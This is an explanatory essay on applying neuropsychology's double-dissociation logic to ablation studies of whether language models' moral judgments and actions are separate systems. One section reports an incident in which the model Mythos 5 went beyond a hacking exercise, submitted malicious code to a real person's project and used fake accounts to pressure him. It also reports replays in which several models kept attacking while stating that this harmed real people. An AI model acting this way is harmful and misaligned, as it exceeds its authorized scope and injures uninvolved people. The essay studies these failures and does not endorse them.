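# Double dissociation and ablation in language models: are evaluative judgment and behavior separate systems?

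## Background: damaged brains and ablated language models

Double dissociation is a pattern of evidence from neuropsychology, the study of the mind through the effects of brain damage. One patient loses ability A but keeps ability B, another loses B but keeps A, and the neuropsychologist infers that the two abilities depend on separate mental systems. Researchers can run a similar experiment on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by ablating part of it. They replace that part's output with zeros, an average or a value from another input, and see what changes. The question is whether the same inference holds for a model's evaluative judgments (its verdicts when asked whether something is good, wrong or harmful) and its behavior (what it does with a request, such as comply or refuse).

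Suppose an intact model correctly labels requests as harmful or harmless 95 percent of the time. When given the same requests to answer, it also responds suitably 95 percent of the time, refusing the harmful ones and helping with the rest. A researcher ablates one small group of components and runs both tests, then restores the model and does the same with a different group. The scores below are invented.

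| | Judgment: correct verdicts | Behavior: suitable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation 1 | 58% | 91% |
| Ablation 2 | 90% | 55% |

After ablation 1, the model identifies harmful requests only slightly better than chance, but it still refuses most of the requests it should. After ablation 2, it often carries out requests that it has classified as harmful. We need several premises besides these four results to conclude that separate mechanisms produce the model's judgments and its behavior, and that each can work when the other is disabled.

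### Single and double dissociation

Each row of the table shows a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. Together, the two rows show a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs task A more than task B and another kind impairs B more than A.

The scores in the table also cross over down the columns, since ablation 1 harms judgment more than ablation 2 does, and ablation 2 harms behavior more. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), distinguishes this pattern from the crossover along the rows, because a pair of patients can show the row pattern without the column pattern. If one patient scores 90 on task A and 70 on task B, and another scores 30 and 50, the first does better on A than on B and the second does better on B than on A. But the second patient scores lower than the first on both tasks, and may simply have more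 damage.

The standard pair of patients comes from research on memory. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to relieve his epilepsy. The seizures eased, but Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of new events. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. His short-term memory was intact. On digit span, a test in which the examiner reads out a string of digits for the patient to repeat, he managed six digits forward and five backward.

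H.M.'s case alone did not show that short-term and long-term memory were separate. According to the dominant theory of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory only by passing through the short-term store, and H.M.'s operation had removed only something extra that the second stage needed. The theory could not explain a patient who learned normally despite a severely impaired short-term memory.

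Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, described K.F., a man of 28 who had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He correctly repeated two spoken digits in 12 of 20 trials, and four digits in 1 of 20. Yet he scored 14.5 on a standard test of learning word pairs, where the average for people in their twenties was 15.72, and he learned a list of ten words in seven trials, while control subjects needed nine on average. Two months later he remembered seven of the ten words.

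Davies reports that when Warrington first told Shallice about K.F., he told her the case was "theoretically impossible". Warrington and Shallice ran tests to show that the deficit lay in memory. K.F. could tap almost without error whenever a chosen digit came up in a spoken list, so he was hearing the digits properly. Letting him point to the numbers on a card instead of saying them made little difference, which suggested that the problem wasn't speech. Together with the amnesic patients, he was evidence for what they called a double dissociation of function within memory.

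The idea of double dissociation is older than the term. In 1825 the French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud stated that two activities are functionally separate if damage can disrupt each without the other, as Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues recount in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (2003). Bouillaud wanted to show that speech depends on the frontal lobes, but his own principle counted against this claim. In *Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, Claude-François Lallemand, and the role of the frontal lobe*, Luzzatti and Whitaker (2001) reanalyzed 147 cases from one of the casebooks he had used. Some patients had frontal damage and no speech disorder, and others had speech disorders with damage elsewhere. Almost all the patients with speech disorders had damage in the left hemisphere, a pattern Bouillaud had not noticed.

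The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. He was considering patients with temporal-lobe damage who had trouble telling things apart by sight. He argued that showing they could still do so by touch would not be enough, because both abilities might rely on the temporal lobes, with sight the more vulnerable. Better evidence would be a second lesion, elsewhere in the brain, that impaired discrimination by touch but not by sight. His definition therefore required two different lesion sites. Davies points out that cognitive neuropsychologists, who study how the mind is organized more than where its functions are located in the brain, later dropped this requirement. An experiment like the one in the table can meet Teuber's stricter definition because the researcher chooses both sites.

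### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

Most layers contain attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, so the vector at the end of "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" can reflect both the lying and the friend. Some of a head's weights determine which positions it draws on, and others determine what it carries over from them. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found that damaging these two sets of weights has different effects. The MLP works on each position separately. It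 consists of thousands of neurons, simple units whose activity depends on the vector they receive, and each active neuron contributes a vector of its own.

Every head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total at each token position, called the residual stream, and later components take their input from that total. A head in layer 3 can therefore affect a neuron in layer 20 directly, without any component in between relaying its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses this view to study five models of roughly two to four billion parameters. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks in total, and between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons.

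After the last layer, the residual stream at a given position is a plain sum:

*r* = *C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ

Here each *C* is what one component has added at that position, and the token's original vector counts as one of these terms. A component is any part of the model whose output enters the sum, whether a single neuron, a head or an entire layer. The model rescales *r* and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a higher logit makes that token more probable as the next one. For a yes-or-no question, a researcher can read the verdict from the logits of "Yes" and "No". Behavior usually takes many tokens, which the model produces one at a time, computing each from the text so far.

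### Ablation and patching

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computed that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation replaces the output with the same component's output on another text chosen at random, so the replacement is typical of the component but carries no information about the current text.

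The choice of ablation method matters because later components were trained alongside the ones a researcher removes. A head might add nearly the same vector for every text, and so carry no information about the question, but setting its output to zero could still give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), this is why researchers regard zero ablation as the more aggressive method. In that paper's experiments, which cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, zero ablation required keeping more components. The choice does not always change the findings. For example, Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

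Information in the residual stream can also lie along a direction, an axis in the space of possible vectors, to which many components contribute. Ablating a direction replaces the part of the vector that lies along that axis with zero and leaves the rest alone. If *h* is the vector and *v* is a direction of length one, the new vector is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

In two dimensions, for example, *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0) give *h*′ = (0, 4). *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applied this formula after every layer to test whether removing a direction would restore normal language in a model with some of its heads disabled. The direction was the average internal vector while a model processed transcripts of recorded speech from patients with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, minus the average for healthy speakers.

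Interchange patching, which most of the literature calls activation patching, replaces an internal value in a run on one input with the corresponding value from a run on another. Resample ablation performs the same operation, but in patching the researcher chooses the second input to create a particular contrast. Li and Subramani describe pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible but have different right answers. For example, a researcher could pair "Maria returned the wallet" with "Maria stole the wallet" and ask each time whether she did wrong. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first pushes the verdict toward "Yes", that output carries something the verdict depends on. An ablation would show only that the model does worse without that output.

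### Direct and total effect

The final vector is a sum, and the step from it to the logits is close to linear for any one input. A researcher can therefore work out how much each component contributes to an answer's score without ablating anything. This contribution, with all other components held fixed, is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the researcher ablates the component and lets the later components' outputs change as a result.

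Suppose the answer "No" has a logit of 2.0, and one head contributes 0.5 of that. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit to about 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which ablating a head that contributes 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, which here would leave it at 1.8. The head's direct effect is 0.5, and the total effect of ablating it is 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is due to self-repair, in which later components change and offset part of the loss.

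Conversely, an early head may add nothing directly to the score of "No" but still have a large total effect, because a later head depends on the information it supplies. The scores in the opening table reflect total effects, since the researcher ablates the components and lets the rest of the model run. A component may therefore contribute to a score even if ablating it barely changes that score.

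### How an ablated model differs from a patient

While H.M. was alive, doctors could not determine how much of his brain Scoville had removed. After his death, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014), in *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain*, reconstructed the brain from stained slices. They found a significant amount of remaining hippocampal tissue and a small lesion in the left orbitofrontal cortex, well away from the medial temporal lobe. K.F. was injured in an accident that left him unconscious for ten weeks, so no one had planned the extent of the damage.

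Researchers who disable an attention head in a language model know exactly which head they have disabled and can restore it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used this to search for the heads behind aphasia-like output. The procedure disabled heads until a classifier gave the model's story a probability above one half of belonging to the target type of aphasia. It then restored heads, one at a time or in batches, wherever the probability stayed above one half. Restoring any one of the heads that were still disabled at the end lowered the probability to one half or less.

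Ablations are also easy to repeat. Roll and colleagues zeroed portions of seven kinds of weight matrix, across layers and at four levels of severity, in five models of about a billion parameters each. They compared the results of 2,528 such interventions, using a fixed set of 20 prompts for the main analyses. Neuropsychologists cannot assemble a comparable series of patients, whose brains also differ before any damage. To draw a conclusion about normal memory from H.M. and K.F., they have to assume that the two men's minds had the same basic organization before the damage. Two copies of a model are identical, so both rows of the opening table can describe damage to the same system.

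Roll and colleagues caution that even precise ablation can create internal states unlike those the model had in training. They treat their results as a controlled stress test, which does not directly show what a component normally does.

Patients also change after the injury. K.F. had great difficulty with language at first, but his speech improved over several years before Warrington and Shallice tested him. As Davies notes, a patient may relearn a task or find another way of doing it, so a test score reflects both the damage and the recovery. An ablated model does not relearn, because its weights stay the same unless someone trains it again. Any compensation, like the 0.3 in the example above, takes place within the same computation as the ablation.

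## Evaluative judgment and behavior: what they are and how they come apart

People's behavior often diverges from their evaluative judgments, since most of us sometimes do things we call wrong. Philosophers have an account of how this is possible, and the gap is extreme in some neurological patients.

### Watson's two systems

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished valuing something from desiring it. To value a thing is to think it good or worth pursuing, and a person can desire a thing without thinking so. Watson's examples include a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both want to do something in which they see no value, not even a value too small to justify doing it.

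In Watson's account, a person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, produces her judgments about what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. A kleptomaniac's thefts seem unfree, on this account, because her desire to steal operates independently of what she judges worth doing.

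Watson defined these two systems by the role that considerations play in a person's judgments and actions, and left open what mechanism produces them. The systems therefore need not be two separate mechanisms that a researcher could look for by ablation. A single process for ranking options might give kindness a lot of weight when someone reflects calmly and very little when she is angry. Her judgments and her actions would then rest on different considerations, even though one mechanism had produced both.

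Separate mechanisms would not show that an agent values anything, either. Imagine a heating system with one sensor for a display that reads "too cold" and another for the boiler. If either sensor fails, the part that relies on the other still works correctly. The display and boiler control are separate systems and show a double dissociation, but the device has no values.

Watson expected the two systems to overlap a great deal. He argued that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act in suitable circumstances, that would count against its being her value. By the same test, if a model's verdicts had no influence on its actions under any conditions, we would have reason to deny that they expressed its values. The case for calling the judgments the model's own would weaken as an experiment separated them more completely from behavior.

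Watson identified a person's values with the principles and ends she would say, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, define a good and defensible life. Not everything she says about right and wrong expresses a value in this sense. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still say so, and feel guilty at the thought of it, while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson counted this attitude as a product of upbringing, not a value. A language model could likewise learn to produce the sentence "divorce is wicked" from its training text, whether or not it had anything Watson would call a value.

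*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a deeper objection to Watson's account, that he gives no criteria for deciding which values are rational, and so no reason to rank them above desires. Someone who found separate mechanisms for judgment and behavior in a model would face a version of this problem, because nothing about the wiring would show that the judgment mechanism represents the model's real point of view.

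### The patient EVR

EVR, called Elliot in some of the literature, was an accountant, father of two and community leader. When he was 35, an operation for a brain tumor left him with damage to both sides of the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. According to Linquist and Bartol's *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, he then lost his job through lateness and disorganization, he lost his savings in an ill-conceived business partnership, and his marriage ended. He also struggled with small decisions. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that he could spend hours choosing a restaurant, discussing each one's seating plan and menu.

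Yet his scores on tests of intelligence, memory and social comprehension were normal or better. In *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge*, Saver and Damasio (1991) gave him tasks about social situations, including finding ways to solve a problem between people, predicting the consequences of an act and reasoning about a moral dilemma. He did at least as well as the comparison subjects. Damasio (1996) described this as typical of such patients, who keep their social knowledge and can use it in the laboratory.

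Eslinger and Damasio, who first reported the case in 1985, called the condition "acquired sociopathy". They contrasted EVR with people who have psychopathic traits from childhood and never learn acceptable social behavior. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* notes that EVR had learned such behavior and practiced it for most of his life.

The philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients to argue against motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), she argued that patients with ventromedial damage still make moral judgments, because they keep the relevant knowledge and use moral words as they did before the injury. But they seem to lack the motivation that should come with those judgments. As evidence, she cited their conduct and the absence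 of the increase in skin sweating that emotionally charged pictures normally cause. If both claims hold, moral judgment does not necessarily bring motivation.

A standard internalist reply is that a lifelong psychopath has never really made moral judgments and only repeats what other people call wrong. This reply is harder to make about EVR, who had lived by his moral judgments into his thirties.

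Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008), questioned whether the patients make the kind of judgment that internalism concerns, such as "I ought to do this, now". The tests ask about hypothetical situations, often involving other people, and a patient who can say what a man in a story should do may never make that kind of judgment in his own life. They also doubted that the evidence showed a loss of moral motivation in particular, because these patients make bad decisions of many kinds.

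According to Linquist and Bartol, Eslinger and Damasio also pointed out that the artificial problems in the tests supply their premises in words and close together, whereas in real life the premises arrive through different senses and at different times, and a patient may fail to put them together. EVR at his desk might then never have noticed that there was anything to decide. Linquist and Bartol conclude that the damage probably spares the middle of decision-making, where a person generates and weighs options, and affects either the recognition that a decision is due or the step from decision to action. Roskies's argument requires the damage to affect the step from decision to action. If it affects recognition instead, EVR didn't judge one way and act another, because he had made no judgment when he acted.

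The claim that moral judgment survives the damage also needs qualification. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, presented moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain. The patients were unusually willing to endorse a distressing act that would save more lives, such as pushing a man into the path of a runaway trolley. Their answers to other kinds of dilemma were normal. Roskies can still appeal to the judgments that did not change, but the patients now show only that moral judgment can be less impaired than conduct, rather than fully intact.

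The dilemma results don't predict how these patients act, either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers more often than comparison groups did, giving up money they could have had. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this is the opposite of the utilitarian choice, and that the players were making real decisions for money, while the dilemmas only involved judging what someone ought to do.

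EVR and patients like him therefore show at most a single dissociation, in which judgment survives better than conduct. A double dissociation would also require patients whose moral judgment was severely impaired while their conduct remained normal.

### Three measures in a language model

Researchers can compare what a human patient says in a consulting room with what he does over several years. A language model, however, produces both its opinions and its actions as strings of tokens, such as "Yes, that is wrong" and "I can't help with that", and computes both from the residual stream with the same final matrix. It even operates a computer by writing commands. Comparing its judgment with its behavior therefore means comparing two kinds of output.

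There is also something to measure before the output. A model's residual stream may differ systematically between harmful and harmless inputs, and many people would call that difference the model's judgment, whatever it goes on to say. That gives three measures:

- **The stated verdict** is the model's answer to an evaluative question, taken from its text or its logits.
- **The internal representation** is a pattern in the residual stream that distinguishes good from bad or harmful from harmless. Researchers usually look for it by recording vectors for many examples of both kinds and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart.
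- **The action** is what the model does when it has a request to answer or a task to complete.

A model's internal representation, stated judgment and behavior can disagree in any combination. For example, a model might represent a request as harmful, call it harmless because the user has demanded that answer, and then refuse it. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers need interventions such as ablation or interchange patching to test whether the model uses it.

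The three measures usually come from very different tests. To get the stated verdict, for example, a researcher asks, "Is it wrong to delete emails that a court has ordered a company to keep? Answer yes or no." The question contains every relevant fact, the answer takes one token, and a model that guesses will be right half the time.

To measure the action, she gives the model control of the company's mail server and tells it to free up disk space. The model has to find the court order in one message among thousands, connect it with the folder it is about to clear, and still take it into account thirty commands later. To measure the internal representation, she trains a probe on one-sentence descriptions of right and wrong acts, then applies it to vectors from the middle of a server log. If the probe performs at chance there, the model may not represent the deletion as wrong, or the probe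 may work only on text like its training sentences.

The server task is easier to disrupt because it is long. Suppose the model gets each of 30 steps right 98 percent of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the run. It then succeeds in about 55 percent of runs (0.98^30). At 95 percent per step, it succeeds in only 21 percent. An ablation that lowered accuracy from 98 to 95 percent on every kind of step, including yes-or-no answers, would hardly change the verdict score but more than halve the behavior score. Differences in task difficulty are also a familiar problem in interpreting dissociations in patients.

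Wording can change a model's actions even when the facts stay the same. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a safe tool keeps failing and a harmful tool works. The researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name, for example "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data", but still told the models about its bad consequences. With the innocent name, OpenAI's o4-mini misused the tool in 59.3 percent of cases, up from 15.8 percent, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 12.2 to 47.1 percent. Sehwag and Siegel conclude that many models avoid alarming words more than they reason about consequences. Such a model could judge an act correctly when asked whether it is harmful and still do it in a realistic task, simply because the question has to contain a word like "harmful" and the task usually doesn't.

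A fairer comparison would be to stop the model at the same point in a task, with the same information available, and either ask for a verdict or let it continue.

### The Mythos 5 replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar comparison after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve hidden text from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it.

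In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. During long tasks, the software around a model periodically summarizes the work so far, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, some stating that the project's maintainer was outside the authorized scope, or that the attack "lands on real people, with real-world consequences". They then either asked the model a direct question or let it continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands.

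Once about four clarifications had been added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its actions did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs (preparing for a further attack counted as continuing). Five other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked under conditions in which they said that doing so would harm real people.

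The size of the gap between judgment and behavior depended on the question used to measure judgment. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear mismatch. For the other models, changing the question removed most of the evidence that judgment and behavior diverged.

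Mythos 5's verdicts also changed as it worked. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned it after each turn, and the further the attack had gone, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain this. Another model reviewed the command results and found that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and favored a link in only one. Watson described something similar in people, whose desires can temporarily influence what they are inclined to call good. If being in the middle of an attack changes a model's answers about the attack, then its judgment is not independent of its behavior.

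What the model read also affected its behavior. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, placing a warning about harm to real people in the model's notes before the attack began cut the share of runs in which the model started one from 83 to 13 percent. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to only 5 percent.

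These results count against the simplest two-system account, in which information about harm reaches the mechanism that answers questions but not the one that chooses actions. Two separate mechanisms could still both use that information, but a single mechanism would explain the mismatch just as well. Suppose Mythos 5 computes one score, from 0 to 1, for how harmful the attack is. It answers "harmful" whenever the score is above 0.5, but in the middle of an attack it stops only if the score exceeds 0.9, since stopping means abandoning the task. If the clarifications raise the score from 0.4 to 0.8, its answers reverse but it attacks as often as before. Before an attack has begun there is less to abandon, so the threshold for holding back might be 0.7, and the same clarifications would be enough to prevent the attack. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the main pattern with a single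 judgment of harm behind both the answers and the actions.

The model may also often not have considered harm unless a question brought it up. This explanation is similar to the suggestion that EVR failed to notice when a decision was due. Järviniemi and colleagues read the written reasoning from runs in which the models attacked, and found explicit thoughts about harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of those runs, depending on the model. They suspect that Anthropic's training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training.

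All of these explanations fit the replays, because the replays changed only what the model read, not its components. If both outputs depended on a single harm score, disabling it should disrupt the verdicts and also remove the effect of early warnings on the attacks. If they depended on two separate systems, it should be possible to disable the source of the verdicts without removing that effect.

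## The argument from a double dissociation to separate systems

Suppose a researcher ablates two groups of components and gets the crossover in the opening table, where one ablation mostly spoils the model's verdicts and the other mostly spoils its responses to requests. To conclude that separate systems produce the two, she needs four premises:

1. Each task isolates one function, so that the questions measure judgment and the requests measure behavior.
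2. Damage removes or weakens one part and leaves the rest working as before.
3. The damaged systems were organized alike before the damage.
4. No account with a single system predicts the pattern.

Davies points out that neuropsychologists also make a more general assumption, that the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components, and use patients to work out what those components are. Someone studying a language model can't make that assumption, because the question is whether judgment and behavior have components of their own.

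### How patients and models meet the first three premises

Few tasks isolate one function. Digit span requires hearing and speech as well as memory, so Warrington and Shallice also asked K.F. to tap and to point. Similarly, an ablation that made a language model answer "No" to everything would cut its verdict score to about 50 percent, even if the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Asking whether Paris is in France would reveal the problem, because the model would answer "No" to that too. Such control tests are easy to run on a model, and fatigue doesn't affect the results even over thousands of tests.

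But two scores from a model can overlap in ways that two scores from a patient rarely do. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to test whether comprehension and production dissociate in language models, as reading and writing do in some patients. A model passed the comprehension test if it gave the right word a higher probability than one particular wrong word. It passed the production test if the right word was its top choice from the whole vocabulary. A word that beats the whole vocabulary also beats the wrong word, so no model could pass the production test and fail the comprehension test. Ablation did not solve the problem, because both scores depended on the probability of the right word and so largely moved together. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that the two abilities are coupled in behavior.

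A researcher who reads both the judgment and the behavior from one set of next-token probabilities could find a dissociation that her own scoring created. Suppose she treats the probability of "harmful" as the judgment and the probability of "Sorry" as the behavior. Because the probabilities sum to one across the vocabulary, whatever raises one of these tends to lower the other. She can avoid this problem by using different prompts to measure the judgment and the behavior.

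The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza called the premise about damage "transparency" in 1986. Davies also quotes Max Coltheart's later version, the principle of subtractivity, under which brain damage can delete or impair existing components "but cannot introduce new ones". A patient can find another way of doing a task without violating this principle, as long as she uses components she already had. An ablated model satisfies the principle better than any patient, because its weights stay the same and no new component can appear. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) claims a similar advantage for comparing patients with models that lack a function by design, because the absence is exact, verifiable and reproducible.

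The same premise requires the remaining parts to work as before, and here a model may do worse than a patient, because of self-repair.

Two ablations of one model satisfy the third premise, universality, exactly, which two patients never do. But the conclusion then covers only that model, and a researcher who wants to generalize to other models has to assume that training organizes them in the same way.

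Averaging scores raises another difficulty. Caramazza, whom Davies quotes, argued that averaging patients' scores makes sense only if all the patients have the same damage in every respect that matters to the theory. Someone testing a model averages over prompts, and the model may not process them all in the same way. It might classify a request for bomb-making instructions as harmful by its vocabulary, and a request for a fake invoice by the intention behind it. An average of 72 percent could then mean moderate impairment on both kinds of request, or 95 percent on one and 49 percent on the other.

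### Single dissociations and task difficulty

Many people can walk normally but can hardly run. Chater and Ganis, in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, point out that running uses the same parts of the body as walking but demands more from them, so poor stamina affects running first. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this misleading pattern a resource artifact. The resource can be anything that performance depends on and that damage reduces, such as stamina, attention or the number of working attention heads.

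A single dissociation is therefore weak evidence for separate systems. The gap in the second row of the opening table, between 90 percent on judgment and 55 percent on behavior, might arise only because responding to a request, like the mail-server task, takes more steps than answering yes or no.

In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice distinguished three kinds of single dissociation. Suppose healthy people score about 95 on both tasks:

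- **Classical:** the patient performs one task at a normal level and the other far below it, for example 94 and 40.
- **Strong:** the patient is below normal on both tasks but very much worse on one, for example 75 and 30.
- **Trend:** the patient does worse on one task than on the other, but by too little to count as strong, for example 75 and 62.

The normal score in a classical dissociation can conceal a large loss of the underlying capacity. Bates and colleagues describe a common pattern for well-practiced tasks, in which performance stays near its maximum until a person has lost a substantial part of the capacity, and then drops sharply. Classical dissociations seem the most informative because a normal score suggests that the damage missed everything the task needs, but this pattern weakens that inference.

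The types are also hard to tell apart in practice. A patient might score just above the cutoff for normal on one task and just below it on the other. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray therefore proposed in *Wanted* that a dissociation should also require a statistically significant difference between the two scores. In the simulations in *Detecting dissociations in single case studies* (2006), the tests generally had only low to moderate power to detect either type, and in most scenarios a patient with a strong dissociation was more likely to be classified as classical than as strong. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes dropping the distinction and requiring only an unusually large difference between tasks.

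Statistical significance is too easy to achieve with a language model. With 2,000 prompts, a score near 90 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so an ablation that lowered judgment by five points and behavior by one would produce a significant difference. The test should be whether the difference is unusual for damage of that size.

Bates and colleagues offer a way to decide that takes into account the correlation between the two tests. They compared four pairs of tests in two large groups of neurological patients, and the correlations between paired tests ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. When two scores normally fall together, even a moderate gap between them is unusual, while a patient with very low scores on both may be typical. Researchers who ignored the correlation would have missed many dissociated patients.

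The equivalent for a model would be to ablate several hundred random groups of components, each the same size as the group of interest, and see how the two scores usually change. If most of these ablations lowered judgment and behavior by similar amounts, a judgment score of 58 with a behavior score of 91 would be unusual. But if behavior usually stayed near 91 regardless of the judgment score, the first row of the table would show a typical effect of ablating that many components.

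### When one resource can produce both dissociations

Finding a second patient with the opposite pattern does not always rule out a resource artifact. Bates and colleagues imagine one patient with 75 percent of some resource left and another with 30 percent. On task A, performance falls in proportion to the resource, so they score 75 and 30. On task C, performance hardly falls as the first of the resource is lost and then collapses, so they might score 98 and 10. The first patient does better on C than on A and the second shows the reverse, although they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost.

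The second patient is worse on both tasks, however. If both scores depend on one shared resource, and having more of it never lowers either score, a crossover in which each patient is worse on a different task is impossible. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the amounts of the resource that remain after ablations 1 and 2:

If *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂, both scores are at least as high after ablation 1 as after ablation 2.

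If *r*₂ ≥ *r*₁, both scores are at least as high after ablation 2 as after ablation 1.

In either case, the ablation that harms judgment more must also harm behavior at least as much. The scores in the opening table don't fit this pattern. The judgment scores, 58 after ablation 1 and 90 after ablation 2, would mean that ablation 1 left less of the resource, but the behavior scores, 91 and 55, would mean that it left more.

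The proof assumes that more of the resource never worsens performance, which is reasonable for stamina or memory but can easily fail for a model's assessment of harm. Suppose the model uses the single harm score that could explain the Mythos 5 replays, labeling a request "harmful" if the score exceeds 0.5 and refusing if it exceeds 0.9. Half of the test requests are harmful and score 0.95, and the rest are harmless and score 0.40. One ablation raises every score by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, and another lowers every score by 0.2.

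| | Score of harmful requests | Score of harmless requests | Correct verdicts | Suitable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Scores raised | 1.00 | 0.60 | 50% | 100% |
| Scores lowered | 0.75 | 0.20 | 100% | 50% |

When the scores go up, the model calls harmless requests harmful but still helps with them. When they go down, it recognizes harmful requests but carries them out. The numbers are invented, but they show how a perfect crossover can come from one system, with both ablations acting on the same quantity. Accuracy depends on the harm score being in the right range, so both raising and lowering it can do damage.

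The direction of the errors would help distinguish this account from one with two systems. If each ablation only shifts a harm score, it should produce only one kind of error. After the first ablation, the model would call some harmless requests harmful, and after the second, it would comply with some harmful requests. If an ablation instead destroyed the information that the verdicts depend on, the model should also call some harmful requests harmless. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately, because overall accuracy combines them.

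### Reversed association

In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which two scores rise or fall together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others.

The easiest way to find a reversed association is to plot one task against the other, with one point for each condition. Here are four invented conditions:

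| Condition | Judgment | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95 | 95 |
| Ablation P | 93 | 70 |
| Ablation Q | 80 | 64 |
| Ablation R | 52 | 58 |

With judgment on the horizontal axis and behavior on the vertical, the points for R, Q, P, and the intact model lie in that order along one rising curve. P impairs behavior more than judgment, and R impairs judgment more than behavior, so the table contains a double dissociation. Yet a single resource could explain all of these results if the intact model has the most of it, P leaves a little less, and Q and R leave less still.

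A further ablation, S, might leave the model with 70 on judgment and 90 on behavior. Both scores are lower than the intact model's. Compared with P, S is lower on judgment but higher on behavior. No curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all five points, so they form a reversed association.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain why a reversed association excludes more single-process accounts than a crossover does. Suppose one process determines both scores, and each score either only rises or only falls as the process becomes more efficient. Then one score plotted against the other must also only rise or only fall, so a reversed association rules out such a process. If we already know that both scores rise with efficiency, a crossover is enough to reject a single process. If one score might fall as the other rises, a single process could produce the crossover,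 and we need a reversed association to reject it.

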